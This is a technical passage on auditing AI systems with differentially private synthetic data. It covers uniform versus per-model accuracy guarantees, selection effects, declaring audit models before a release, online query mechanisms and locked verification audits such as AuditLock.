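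In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and coded each one with 21 yes/no fields, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object. Nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people. Users in those conversations were about twice as likely to start again with a nearly identical prompt as to ask for a small change.

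The published statistics together have an epsilon of at most 0.04. This is low partly because the researchers used a random sample of conversations, so an attacker can't know whether a given conversation was included. For example, an analysis with epsilon = 1 on a secret 2% sample has an epsilon of only about 0.034 for the full set. However, the guarantee is for single conversations, so the epsilon is up to 2 for someone with 50 conversations about images.

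The study shows that a provider can label millions of real conversations and publish useful percentages with strong privacy for each conversation. But Google chose the questions and the groups. For social media, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only groups that matched trends already known from the press, social media and blog posts, so those results can't show how common an unexpected use was. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of prompt length and style.

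Google's table has 21 yes/no fields and 2.1 million conversations, which makes it close in size to the small version of the running example. Google could have given it to a synthesizer such as AIM and released artificial rows. Outside auditors could then have combined the fields in their own ways, although only the combinations in the workload would likely have been accurate.

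## Why an auditor's models must be fixed before the release

An auditor can run any analysis on synthetic rows and get a number. The possible error in that number depends partly on whether the auditor chose the analysis before or after seeing the rows.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Let D be the real table, D̂ the synthetic one and f an auditor's model. The model's averages over the two tables are f(D) and f(D̂), so its error is |f(D̂) − f(D)|. A per-model guarantee means that, for every model f in the class,

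Pr[ |f(D̂) − f(D)| ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − β.

A uniform guarantee means that

Pr[ |f(D̂) − f(D)| ≤ α for every f in the class ] ≥ 1 − β.

Here α is the largest acceptable error, β is a small failure probability, and the probabilities come from the synthesizer's random choices. The formulas differ only in whether "for every f" is outside or inside the probability.

Under a per-model guarantee, if someone names a model before the provider runs the synthesizer, the error for that model is probably small. But different models can fail on different runs, so every run may have a large error for some model. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but anyone allowed to pick a ticket after the draw can pick the winner. In the same way, an auditor who chooses a model after seeing the release could choose one with a large error.

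Under a uniform guarantee, a successful run produces synthetic data that is accurate for every model in the class, so the auditor can choose any of those models afterwards, by any rule. Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2019), in *Synthetic Data Generators*, express this guarantee as a limit on the largest gap between the real and synthetic averages for any model in the class.

For a finite class of models, the union bound turns a per-model guarantee into a uniform one, which covers all the models at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each of k models fails with probability at most β/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most β. The failures don't have to be independent.

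This requires a wider error margin, but not by much, because large errors are very rare. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a margin of

σ × √(2 ln(2k/β))

is enough for all k models. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 1,000 models to 1,000,000 widens the margin by only about 30%.

### Choosing the best or worst result

Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 models, such as versions of a harm classifier or one classifier applied to 1,000 groups of equal size, and the true harm rate is 2% for each. Each estimate from the synthetic data has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Any one estimate is within one percentage point of the true rate about 95% of the time, which looks like a good guarantee for a single model.

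The lowest of the 1,000 readings will be near 0.4%, and the highest near 3.6%. A provider could truthfully report that the synthetic data shows a harm rate of 0.4% for one group, and a critic that it shows 3.6% for another, although both extremes would be due to noise.

| Number of models | Typical lowest reading | Typical highest reading | Margin that covers all models with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
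| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 2.0 points |

With the wider margin, the reading of 0.4% means the true rate is between 0% and 2.4%. That is much less striking, but it's correct. The number of models should include every model the auditor could have reported, even those the auditor looked at and dropped.

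Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, simulated the same problem with samples of 1,000 records. They calculated an error margin for a single candidate and checked how often it covered the truth for all candidates at once. It did so 99.5% of the time with one candidate, 92.6% with 10, 49.4% with 100, and 0.1% with 1,000. They also prove that when the candidates' errors are independent, a margin whose width is set in advance must grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates to cover them all. In practice, models that read the same records often make similar errors, so selection may do less damage than in these examples.

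Choosing a model is harmless if the choice doesn't depend on the release. An auditor can try 1,000 classifiers on public conversations and pick one, and it still counts as a single model when applied to the synthetic data.

Selection also causes problems outside privacy research. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point to Kaggle competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed hidden test set. When the organisers score the best entries on new data, they frequently find that contestants had fitted their models to the reused test set.

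Significance tests don't protect an auditor from this, and on private synthetic data they can be wrong even for a single question. An ordinary test accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for the noise the synthesizer added. *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024) reports that many leading methods produced far too many false positives at epsilon values of 1 or less. Only one of the synthesizers tested, based on a smoothed histogram, kept the false positive rate valid at every epsilon. Private-PGM kept false positives low at epsilon values of 5 and above, but MWEM did not, even at the largest epsilon tested.

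### No release is accurate for every model

For tables with many fields, a provider cannot make a release that is accurate for every possible model, so auditors must declare their models before the release.

For any release, let R be the set of answer patterns that occur in it. After seeing the release, the auditor defines a model f that is 1 for patterns in R and 0 for all others. Every released record has a pattern in R, so f(D̂) is 1. On the real table, f(D) is the share of users whose pattern also appears in the release.

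Suppose an auditor sees the release and then chooses a model that outputs 1 for every pattern of answers in it and 0 for any other pattern. The model's average on the synthetic data is 100%. Its average on the real data is the share of users whose patterns appear in the release. With 40 yes-or-no fields, practically every user has a unique pattern, and differential privacy itself keeps that share small. Let p be the probability that the release would contain a given user's pattern if the provider left her record out. With her record included, the probability is at most e^ε × p. Without her record, her pattern can appear only by coincidence. If the answers were independent coin flips, p for a release of a million records would be at most 1,000,000 divided by 1.1 trillion, or about one in a million. At ε = 1, therefore, fewer than three of the million users would match on average. The model's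 average on the real data would be almost 0%, and the error would be nearly 100 percentage points.

Real answers are correlated, which makes coincidences more common. But as long as the release lacks most users' patterns, the error is more than 50 points. A synthesizer could avoid this only by reproducing most users' unique patterns, which would defeat its purpose of protecting their privacy.

This result is consistent with a per-model guarantee because f depends on the release, so it is different on every run and nobody could have named it in advance. Opoku and Banahene use the reverse of this function, which is 0 on the records an analyst has seen and 1 elsewhere, to show that an audit sample loses its guarantee if analysts can reuse it without limits.

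An auditor is unlikely to use a list of released records as a model, but an ordinary question chosen after seeing the release can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of a noisy histogram with 20 fields, a million users share 3,000 patterns, with about 333 users each. For any model fixed beforehand, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.14 percentage points. But if the auditor looks at the noisy counts and then decides to study people with unusual combinations of answers, defined as patterns with a noisy count between 0 and 10, these counts add up to about 524,000 users, or 52% of the total, even though no real user has any of these patterns.

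The size of the problem depends on the number of fields. The following errors are for a noisy histogram with 1,000,000 users and epsilon = 1, before the provider removes any negative counts.

| Fields | Standard deviation for one fixed model covering half the patterns | Largest error over all possible models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 points | 0.05 points |
| 15 | 0.02 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 0.1 points | 52 points |

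With 10 binary fields, there are only 1,024 patterns, and the total noise across them is small. The histogram is therefore accurate for every possible model, so the auditor can choose models after the release.

This suggests that auditors could declare fields instead of models. *PRISM* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a predictor uses only certain fields, its error rates under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance for those fields and the outcome. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of records. An auditor who can name nine relevant fields and an outcome could ask for a noisy histogram of those ten fields and choose the predictor after the release. A provider could publish ten such tables at epsilon = 0.1 each. For each table, the largest error in any model's measured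 error rate would then be about 0.5 percentage points.

### Classifiers that learn the synthesizer's artefacts

Every synthesizer leaves traces in its output. MST creates correlations between fields that have no direct link in the logs, and a language model may repeat certain phrases. A flexible classifier can learn these traces without the auditor noticing.

One common way to evaluate synthetic data shows how large the resulting errors can be. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) describes the classifier two-sample test, in which a classifier tries to tell real rows from synthetic ones. Suppose half the rows are synthetic and the classifier outputs 1 when it judges a row to be synthetic. Its accuracy is then the average of f(D̂) and 1 − f(D), which rearranges to

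f(D̂) − f(D) = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A classifier that is right 75% of the time has an average output 50 percentage points higher on the synthetic data than on the real data. So whenever a classifier can easily recognize the synthetic rows, the release gives a badly wrong average for at least one model.

Auditors don't have real rows to train such a detector, but a classifier they train for another purpose can still learn an artefact of the synthetic data. Suppose the system refuses 5% of requests, and the synthetic conversations have the same refusal rate. One stock sentence appears in 90% of the synthetic refusals but only 40% of the real ones. An auditor trains a classifier on the synthetic conversations to detect refusals, and it learns to identify them by that sentence. It flags 4.5% of the synthetic conversations as refusals, which is close to the true rate, but it would flag only 2% of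 the real logs. If the auditor later applied it to replies from the real system, the provider might appear to have cut its refusals by more than half.

Testing a classifier on held-out rows, the usual guard against overfitting, doesn't work here if both the held-out rows and the training rows are synthetic. The held-out rows come from the same synthesizer and contain the same stock sentence, so the classifier would score well on them even if it failed on real conversations. It is safer to train the classifier on other data and fix it before the release.

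### Training a model on the release

An auditor sometimes has to fit a model to the synthetic data, for instance to find which fields best predict a refusal. A uniform guarantee can cover this too if the declared class contains the right functions.

Let H be the set of candidate models that the auditor will choose from. Each candidate h has a loss between 0 and 1 on each record, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Let L(h) be the average loss on the real table and L̂(h) the average loss on the synthetic table. Suppose the declared class contains the loss of every candidate, with a uniform error of at most α. Let ĥ be the candidate with the lowest synthetic loss, and h* the one with the lowest real loss. Then

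L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + α ≤ L̂(h*) + α ≤ L(h*) + 2α.

The first and last steps use the uniform guarantee, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest synthetic loss. The loss of ĥ on the real data is therefore within 2α of the lowest real loss of any candidate. The auditor can also report the real loss of ĥ to within α, since the guarantee covers ĥ too.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If α is 3 percentage points, models with true losses of 10% and 16% could both have a synthetic loss of 13%, and the auditor couldn't tell which was better.

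For 1,000 models and 40 fields, the Blum, Ligett and Roth method has an error bound of 11 percentage points, so the chosen model could be up to 22 points worse than the best one, which is too much for most purposes. If the provider instead publishes the losses of all 1,000 candidates with Gaussian noise, they are accurate to within about 0.07 points, and by the same derivation the auditor's choice is within about 0.14 points of the best.

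The declared class has to contain the candidate models' losses, which involve more fields than the models do. A model that predicts refusals from language and whether the question is medical uses two fields, but its loss also depends on the refusal field, because that field shows whether the prediction was right. A class that covers only pairs of fields doesn't cover this loss. In the earlier example, where pairs of fields did not reveal a refusal rate of 21%, a model trained on the synthetic data would predict refusals as if neither field mattered.

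For simple models, accurate marginals can be enough without a list of candidates. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models*, studied models that compute a weighted sum of the fields. They approximate the loss of such a model by a polynomial in which each term involves at most d fields, so marginals of d fields determine the polynomial's average. As the number of records grows, their upper bound on the extra loss from training on synthetic data shrinks to the order of 1/√(d−1), or 1/(d−1) for logistic regression. The bound therefore falls slowly as d increases, while larger marginals are harder to measure. It also multiplies any error in the marginals by (3m)^(d−1), where m is the number of fields used for prediction. For 39 fields and marginals of three, this factor is about 13,700.

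Their experiments gave much better results than the theory guarantees. At epsilon = 2, training models on synthetic instead of real data reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except on a small heart disease dataset, where it fell by 2.2%. But they prove that for some data, no synthesizer that only preserves marginals can do much better than the theoretical limit. An auditor can therefore expect simple models trained on a good release to work reasonably well, but can't be sure that a particular model will.

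Naming the outcome in advance can also make the data more accurate for predicting it. By default, the PRISM synthesizer by Asiaee and colleagues puts 65% of the privacy budget into marginals that link the outcome to the fields chosen for predicting it. Predictors trained on its output did better than those trained on output from general-purpose synthesizers, especially at small epsilons.

### VC dimension and neural networks

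The logarithm of k is useless when a class has infinitely many models, such as all weighted sums of 40 fields. The VC dimension replaces it, and is the largest number of records the class can divide in every possible way.

In the union bound, models that give the same answers on the same records count as one. A million records have 2^1,000,000 possible sets of yes/no answers, but a class of models with VC dimension v can produce at most (em/v)^v of them on m records, where e ≈ 2.718. For yes/no models based on weighted sums of 40 fields, v is 41. On a million records, the natural logarithm of the number of distinct answer sets is at most about 455, which is small enough for the union bound, compared with 693,147 for all possible answer sets.

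For ordinary random samples without privacy, *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) gives the required sample size as a constant times

(v + ln(1/β)) / α².

Dwork and colleagues note that once a sample is large enough for a whole class of models, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses models from that class in advance or while exploring the data.

Bousquet and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough for a uniform guarantee without privacy, but that a private release also requires a private algorithm that can learn the class. Some very simple classes don't meet this condition. The class of models that test whether a value is above x, with one model for each real number x, has a VC dimension of only 1, but no private algorithm can learn it when there are infinitely many possible values. Tables with a fixed, finite list of values avoid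 this problem, which is another reason to set the ranges for numerical fields in advance.

Neural networks have a very large VC dimension. For example, in a network with 40 yes/no inputs, one hidden unit can recognize exactly one pattern. It adds 1 for each "yes" that belongs to the pattern, subtracts 1 for each "yes" that doesn't, and switches on only if the total reaches the maximum. An output unit switches on if any hidden unit is on. With a million hidden units and about 42 million weights, such a network can pick out any million patterns, so its VC dimension is at least a million. One setting of its weights is the memorizing function that defeats every release with unique records.

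Declaring "all neural networks of this design" as the class therefore gives no useful guarantee. For 1,000,000 users and 40 fields, the Blum, Ligett and Roth rate is about 12 percentage points for weighted sums, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the network, it is more than 300 points, which rules nothing out because an average can't be off by more than 100. The auditor has no limit on how wrong a network trained on the release might be about the real logs, even though training rarely produces a pure memorizer and large networks often do better on new data than their VC dimension would suggest.

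A harm classifier with 8 billion weights counts as one model if none of its weights will change after the release. The auditor can also leave a few choices open. If the network gives each record a score and the auditor will later choose the cut-off above which a record counts as harmful, the class of possible classifiers has a VC dimension of 1. If the auditor will fit a weighted sum of ten network outputs, the VC dimension is at most 11. Auditors can therefore use powerful models if most of the training takes place before the release and on other data.

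### Why privacy does not prevent this

Theorems from research on adaptive data analysis show that differential privacy makes it safer to choose questions after seeing earlier answers. But they concern a different error from the one that arises when an auditor chooses models after seeing the release.

Suppose the provider's million users are a random sample from a larger population, such as everyone who might use the system. A model's average can then be taken over the synthetic records, the logs or the population. The theorems limit the gap between the log and population averages. An auditor who has only synthetic data also needs a limit on the gap between the synthetic and log averages, which privacy doesn't provide.

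The gap between the logs and the population can itself be serious. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that exact averages over roughly log(k)/α² records can answer k questions to within α if the questions are fixed in advance. If an analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, about k/α² records may be necessary. Adding privacy noise to the answers reduces this to about √k/α². Ignoring constants, 1,000 questions with an error of one percentage point require 69,000 records if the questions are fixed, 10 million if they are adaptive and answered exactly, and 316,000 if they are adaptive and answered with privacy noise.

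Dwork and colleagues prove that if an event is unlikely for each fixed model, such as the logs being unrepresentative of the population, it remains unlikely for a model that a private algorithm chooses using those same logs. They call this step, which a per-model guarantee alone doesn't allow, a "re-ordering of quantifiers". It works because the event depends on which people were in the sample, and a private algorithm reveals little about that. The argument doesn't extend to a synthesizer's errors, because they come from its own noise, which isn't hidden from an auditor who chooses models by looking at the noisy result.

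For example, the memorizing function averages almost 0% in both the logs and the population, but 100% in the synthetic data.

Bassily and colleagues state that if a method is private and its answers are accurate for the sample, they are also accurate for the population. A synthetic dataset meets the accuracy condition only for its declared class. They sum up their more general result as "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it", meaning that a private method's error on the population is close to its error on the sample. But measuring the error on the sample requires the real sample, so the provider can do it but the auditor can't.

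Even the gap between logs and population has a useful bound only when epsilon is small. A theorem by Dwork and colleagues limits this gap to τ with 95% probability if epsilon is at most τ/2 and there are at least 12 × ln(80)/τ² records. To limit the gap to one percentage point, the theorem requires about 526,000 records and an epsilon of at most 0.005. For a release at epsilon = 1, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because τ must be at least 2 and two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

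*Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (Nikolov and Tang, 2026) discusses an earlier algorithm that answers questions one at a time with noise. The algorithm stays private whatever the analyst asks, but its errors can be much larger if the analyst uses earlier answers to choose questions that correlate with the noise. The paper's new algorithm stays accurate for adaptive questions too, but it consults the real data as it answers, which isn't possible with a finished synthetic dataset.

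### What to write down before the release

Opoku and Banahene recommend fixing the intended use, the candidate synthetic files, the analyses, an acceptable error for each analysis and the schedule before anyone opens the protected data. For a private synthetic release, the auditor's list has to exist even earlier, because the synthesizer needs it. It should cover the following:

- The exact code and weights of every model. If a language model does the classifying, this includes its version and the full prompt.
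- The fields each model reads, and the groups for which the auditor will compare results. A rate within a group needs both the count of affected people and the size of the group.
- Anything the auditor will choose later, such as a cut-off or the weights in a regression, along with the range of permitted choices.
- The outcome and the loss function, if the auditor will train a model on the release.
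- The largest error that would still leave each result useful.

*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) includes equalized odds among its fairness measures. Equalized odds compares how often a system makes a positive prediction for members of different groups who had the same true outcome. The declared class must therefore include the system's prediction, the true outcome and the group together.

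Counting the models shows how large the class is. For the 40-field table, a declaration might look like this:

| Declared item | Number of models |
|---|---|
| A fixed harm classifier, averaged over all users | 1 |
| The same classifier within 50 groups, with the size of each group | 100 |
| A risk score from 0 to 100, with the cut-off left open | 100 |
| Every combination of answers to every three fields | 79,040 |
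| Total | 79,241 |

The last item accounts for most of the total, but it is worth including. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a broad list, such as all marginals of three fields, to reduce the risk of poor results for unanticipated questions. With the Blum, Ligett and Roth method, declaring 79,241 models instead of 1,000 raises the error bound only from 11 to 13 percentage points, so auditors who are unsure whether they will need a model should usually declare it. With AIM, which measures only some of the marginals, a longer list can reduce accuracy more, so the auditor should mark the most important items.

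The auditor must also be able to prove when the list was written. To do this, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the provider runs the synthesizer. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and publishing only the hash keeps the list private until the auditor chooses to reveal it. Opoku and Banahene stored hashes of their own plans in a local file but publicly timestamped them only after the audits, so outsiders have to trust their account of the order of events.

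Auditors will still notice patterns in the synthetic data that were not on the list, and some will be real. They should report these separately, with the number of analyses they tried, and treat them as leads until someone has checked them against the real logs.

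## Options when the models cannot be named in advance

Auditors often find out what to ask by looking at data. Someone reading synthetic conversations might notice that the system seems to refuse people who mention a disability, a pattern nobody had thought to test for. An auditor who cannot name the models in advance can ask for a release that covers a broad class of models instead of a specific list, put questions to the provider one at a time, check findings from the synthetic data against the real logs, or run its own code where the provider keeps the logs.

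### Declaring a broad class of models

For numerical fields, the declared class can be all models whose output varies smoothly. Suppose every field is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a user's messages that a safety filter flagged. Let the distance between two records be the largest difference in any one field. A model f is L-Lipschitz if, for all records x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

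With L = 1, changing every field by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. A risk score that rises gradually can qualify even if a huge neural network computes it, because the definition limits only how steep the score is.

The Wasserstein distance W between two tables is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one table into the other. For any pairing of real and synthetic records, an L-Lipschitz model's outputs on each pair differ by at most L times the distance between the two records, so its average outputs on the two tables differ by at most L times the average distance. The pairing with the smallest average distance therefore limits the error to L × W. Kantorovich duality shows that W is exactly the largest error of any 1-Lipschitz model, so no smaller bound holds for the whole class.

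If W is small, the guarantee holds uniformly over the infinite class of Lipschitz models, so auditors can choose any of them after seeing the release. *Private Evolution Converges* (2025) notes that this also makes the data useful for any task with a Lipschitz loss, including training some predictors.

*Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2022) gives an efficient private algorithm with this kind of guarantee. The paper also mentions that adding Laplace noise to every record is a simpler way to avoid tailoring data to a list of questions. But with 40 fields and epsilon = 1, that noise would have a scale of 40 on values between 0 and 1. *Algorithmically Effective Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (He, Vershynin and Zhu, 2023) develops the approach further. Ignoring constants, the error falls as (εn)^(−1/d) for n users and d fields.

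The reason resembles the problem with noisy histograms. A million users at epsilon = 1 can support about a million cells before the noise obscures the counts. With 5 fields, a million cells allow about 16 ranges per field, so each value can be off by about a sixteenth of the field's full range. With 40 fields, a million cells are too few for even two ranges per field.

| Numerical fields | Ranges per field | Approximate error for 1-Lipschitz models |
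|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

An error of 0.5 is no better than ignoring the logs, because a synthetic table with every value set to 0.5 would be within 0.5 of every record, which keeps W at or below 0.5. The guarantee is therefore useful only for a few fields. Even with 5 fields, a score that rises from 0 to 1 as one field goes from 0.45 to 0.55 has L = 10, and its error could be 60 percentage points.

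Donhauser, Lokna and colleagues (2023), in *Certified private data release for sparse Lipschitz functions*, avoid much of this problem by covering only models that read a few fields each. Their method is meant for analysts who don't know their questions in advance. They take the largest Wasserstein distance over all small groups of fields instead of comparing whole records, so the rate depends mainly on group size and much less on the total number of fields.

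With 40 fields there are 780 pairs, and if each pair gets an equal share of epsilon = 1, the formula above gives an error of roughly 0.03. For the 9,880 groups of three, the error is about 0.2. A better algorithm need not split the budget equally, but models that read two fields are much easier to cover than models that read five.

Other restrictions on the statistics can help. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) points out that Lipschitz guarantees are too pessimistic for statistics that are smoother than the Lipschitz condition requires. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (2026) considers averages of functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the fields. The corresponding distance averages over all possible weighted sums, so the error for the one an auditor cares about could be larger than that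 average.

Yes/no classifiers fall outside the Lipschitz class because their output jumps between two values. Suppose a classifier marks users as "frequently flagged" if more than half their messages were flagged. If the share of flagged messages is 0.499 for every user in the real table and 0.501 for every user in the synthetic one, the Wasserstein distance between the tables is 0.002, but the classifier marks nobody in the real table and everybody in the synthetic one. The auditor could use a gradual score instead, if that would still answer the audit question.

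Yes/no fields cause a different problem. In the running example, any two different records are at distance 1, so every model with outputs between 0 and 1 is 1-Lipschitz. The class then includes the model that memorizes the release, and no private release of 40 fields can be accurate for that model. Measuring distance by the share of fields that differ doesn't help much, because changing the refusal field alone moves a record by only 1/40. The refusal rate therefore has L = 40, and measuring it to within one percentage point requires W to be at most 0.00025.

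With this option, the provider can publish the data once and go offline, and auditors don't have to tell anyone what they are investigating. Auditors still have to trust that the provider ran the algorithm correctly on the true logs.

### Answering questions as they come

If the provider stays online, it can correct the synthetic data whenever an auditor's question exposes an error. Hardt and Rothblum proposed a method for this in 2010, called private multiplicative weights. It updates weights much as MWEM does, but the auditor picks the questions and can choose each one after seeing all the earlier answers.

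The provider starts with equal weights on every possible record. For each question, it then does the following:

1. It calculates the average under the current weights and the average in the real logs.
2. It adds noise to the gap between them and compares the result with a noisy threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the synthetic answer and leaves the weights alone.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the real answer with noise and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

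Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points. The auditor asks what share of users had a medical question refused. The share is 4.1% in the weighted synthetic records and 3.8% in the logs. The gap is below the threshold, so the auditor receives 4.1%. The auditor then asks what share of users write in another language and were flagged. This share is 6% in the synthetic records and 0.9% in the logs, so the gap exceeds the threshold. The provider returns about 0.9% and multiplies the weights of the matching synthetic records by 0.975, which lowers their share to 5.9%. The adjustment is small because a larger one could make other answers less accurate.

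The provider uses privacy budget only when the gap is above the threshold. One user can change any gap by at most one millionth. In a run of gaps below the threshold, raising the noisy threshold by one millionth therefore hides that user's effect on all the comparisons at once. The privacy loss for the run is the same whether it contains ten questions or ten thousand.

The number of updates also has a limit. *Iterative Constructions and Private Data Release* (2011) gives it as

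4 × ln(number of possible records) / a²,

where a is the error that triggers an update. The proof tracks the relative entropy between the real table and the weights, a measure of how different they are. It starts at no more than the logarithm of the number of possible records, which is 27.7 for 40 yes/no fields. Each update lowers it by at least a²/4, and it can't go below zero. For an error of 5 percentage points, the limit is about 44,000 updates, however many questions the auditor asks. For an error of one point, it is about 1.1 million.

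The amount of noise depends on the form of differential privacy. If the provider divided epsilon = 1 among 44,000 noisy answers, Laplace noise would average 4.4 percentage points per answer, almost as much as the error the method is supposed to correct. Gaussian noise, with the delta used earlier, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.12 points. The comparisons need noise as well, so the real figures would be higher. According to *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (2012), the error of Hardt and Rothblum's method grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, even if the auditor adapts them to earlier answers, so going from 1,000 questions to 1,000,000 only doubles it.

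A simpler service may be enough for a human auditor. If the provider expects at most 1,000 questions, it can add Laplace noise to each real answer. The average error is 0.1 percentage points, the same as for a list of questions fixed in advance. Multiplicative weights become worthwhile when software searches hundreds of thousands of groups for the worst-treated one.

Like MWEM, the method needs a weight for every possible record, so it is impractical for 40 yes/no fields. *Fast Private Data Release Algorithms for Sparse Queries* (2011) notes this requirement and gives a faster version for models that count only a few of the possible patterns. The original method answers only questions about averages, but *Private Multiplicative Weights Beyond Linear Queries* (2014) extends it to tasks such as fitting a logistic regression.

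The larger drawback is that the auditor depends on the provider. The provider has to keep the service running throughout the audit, and the auditor has to trust every answer. The provider also sees each question as it arrives, so it could guess what the auditor is about to report and fix the problem or explain it away first. An independent operator could run the service instead, if both sides trust it with the logs.

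### Exploring synthetic data, then confirming on real data

Statistical agencies have long used a less demanding arrangement. An agency releases synthetic data for an analyst to explore freely. The analyst then submits a finished analysis to a verification server, which runs it on both the synthetic and the confidential data and reports how much the results differ. Opoku and Banahene trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Reiter and colleagues. Researchers later built such a system for data on US federal employees and developed differentially private versions.

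According to Opoku and Banahene, users of the US Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta, which is based on a household survey, test their code on synthetic records. Census staff then repeat the analysis on the real records and give users the results after checking that the output doesn't disclose anything about individuals.

Companies also use synthetic data as a preview of real data. EU competition law requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* dates the final decision on how Google must do this to July 16, 2026. Google lets eligible rivals request a synthetic dataset of up to 10 million queries before they buy access to the real one. Auditors can't use this programme, but it has the same structure.

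The provider in the running example could release the synthetic data at epsilon = 0.8 and keep 0.2 for checking the auditor's 20 most important findings, at 0.01 each. Noise would change each confirmed count by an average of 100 users, or 0.01 percentage points, and with 95% probability all 20 would be within 0.06 points of their true values. For a group of only 2,000 users, however, an error of 100 users is 5% of the group.

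Choosing a finding late does no harm here because the confirmation uses fresh noise that is independent of the choice. The auditor may have picked the finding because the synthesizer's noise exaggerated it, but that noise does not affect the confirmation. In the earlier histogram example, the synthetic counts put 52% of the total in patterns that no real user had, and a confirmation would have returned a figure close to zero for that share.

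Auditors should decide beforehand how many findings they will try to confirm, and they should report all the results, including the failures. Confirmation can correct false leads, but it can't uncover a problem that the synthetic data hid so well that nobody thought to check for it.

### Locked audits with a control that must fail

The confirmation above concerns averages over the logs. An auditor may instead want to know whether a predictor trained on the synthetic data works as well as one trained on real records. Opoku and Banahene designed AuditLock, a stricter verification server, to answer this question.

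The data holder sets aside a sealed sample of real records not used to make the synthetic data. Before opening it, the holder fixes the whole plan, including the largest acceptable loss gap for each analysis. The holder then trains the same predictor once on synthetic data and once on real data, and measures the difference in their average loss on the sealed sample. The synthetic data passes only if this gap plus an error margin is within the preset limit.

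The margin has to cover all the comparisons at once. For m sealed records, k comparisons, a single look at the results and losses between 0 and 1, the simplest version is

√(2 ln(2k/β) / m),

where β is the probability that any margin fails. With 16,000 records, five synthetic files and β = 0.05, the margin is 0.026. It would fail even a perfect synthesizer at a tolerance of 0.02. A sharper formula uses the fact that the two predictors usually agree, and reduces the margin to about 0.003.

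AuditLock also tests whether the audit can detect bad data. One candidate, the negative control, draws every field independently, which destroys all relations between fields. If the audit can't show that this file is outside the tolerance, passing is weak evidence that a file is good. The audit failed this test on hospital data on diabetes, where the control's gap was only 0.003 against a tolerance of 0.080, and Opoku and Banahene excluded that case. When they rechecked their earlier studies with a stricter rule, they could not show that the control was outside the tolerance in any of the five cases from a public machine learning repository.

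They then ran two rounds with rules fixed beforehand. The first used census survey data from Pennsylvania and Illinois and a table of telescope measurements. The second used survey data from Ohio and Georgia, and they tested each synthetic file with two kinds of predictor. The loss was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The tolerance was 0.02 in the first round and 0.010 or 0.015 in the second.

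| Candidate | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control, every field drawn independently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Second sample of real records | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Gaussian copula, which links fields through correlations | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Each field drawn separately given the outcome | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Neural network generators | 1 of 18 fits | 0 of 12 tables |

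The neural networks were trained on only 4,000 rows with default settings, so these results don't show that such generators are generally unsuitable. In a less rigorous follow-up on another dataset, they passed when trained on 16,000 rows. The copula's success also depended partly on how Opoku and Banahene set the tolerances. For each one, they measured how much two real samples differ and rounded up to the next 0.005. Without the rounding, no synthetic file would have passed in the second round.

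None of the synthetic files in those two rounds was differentially private. An earlier study of California survey data included private histograms, at epsilon = 0.5, 1 and 4. All three passed, with gaps almost identical to that of a similar method without privacy. But that study used a looser tolerance of 0.05, and the histograms only had to preserve the relation between each field and the outcome.

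In the first round, AuditLock passed 6 of the 24 synthetic candidates that weren't controls. A check that ignored the error margins and accepted any measured gap below the tolerance would have passed 13. Most of the extra passes were neural network files whose results looked good partly by chance.

### Why a sealed sample wears out

An auditor who can keep asking questions about the sealed sample can eventually reconstruct it. Suppose the auditor knows whose records are in the sample but not whom the system refused. For each question, the auditor gives every person a random plus or minus sign and asks for the signed average of the refusals. Each answer gives an equation in the unknown refusals, and with enough equations the auditor can work out who was refused.

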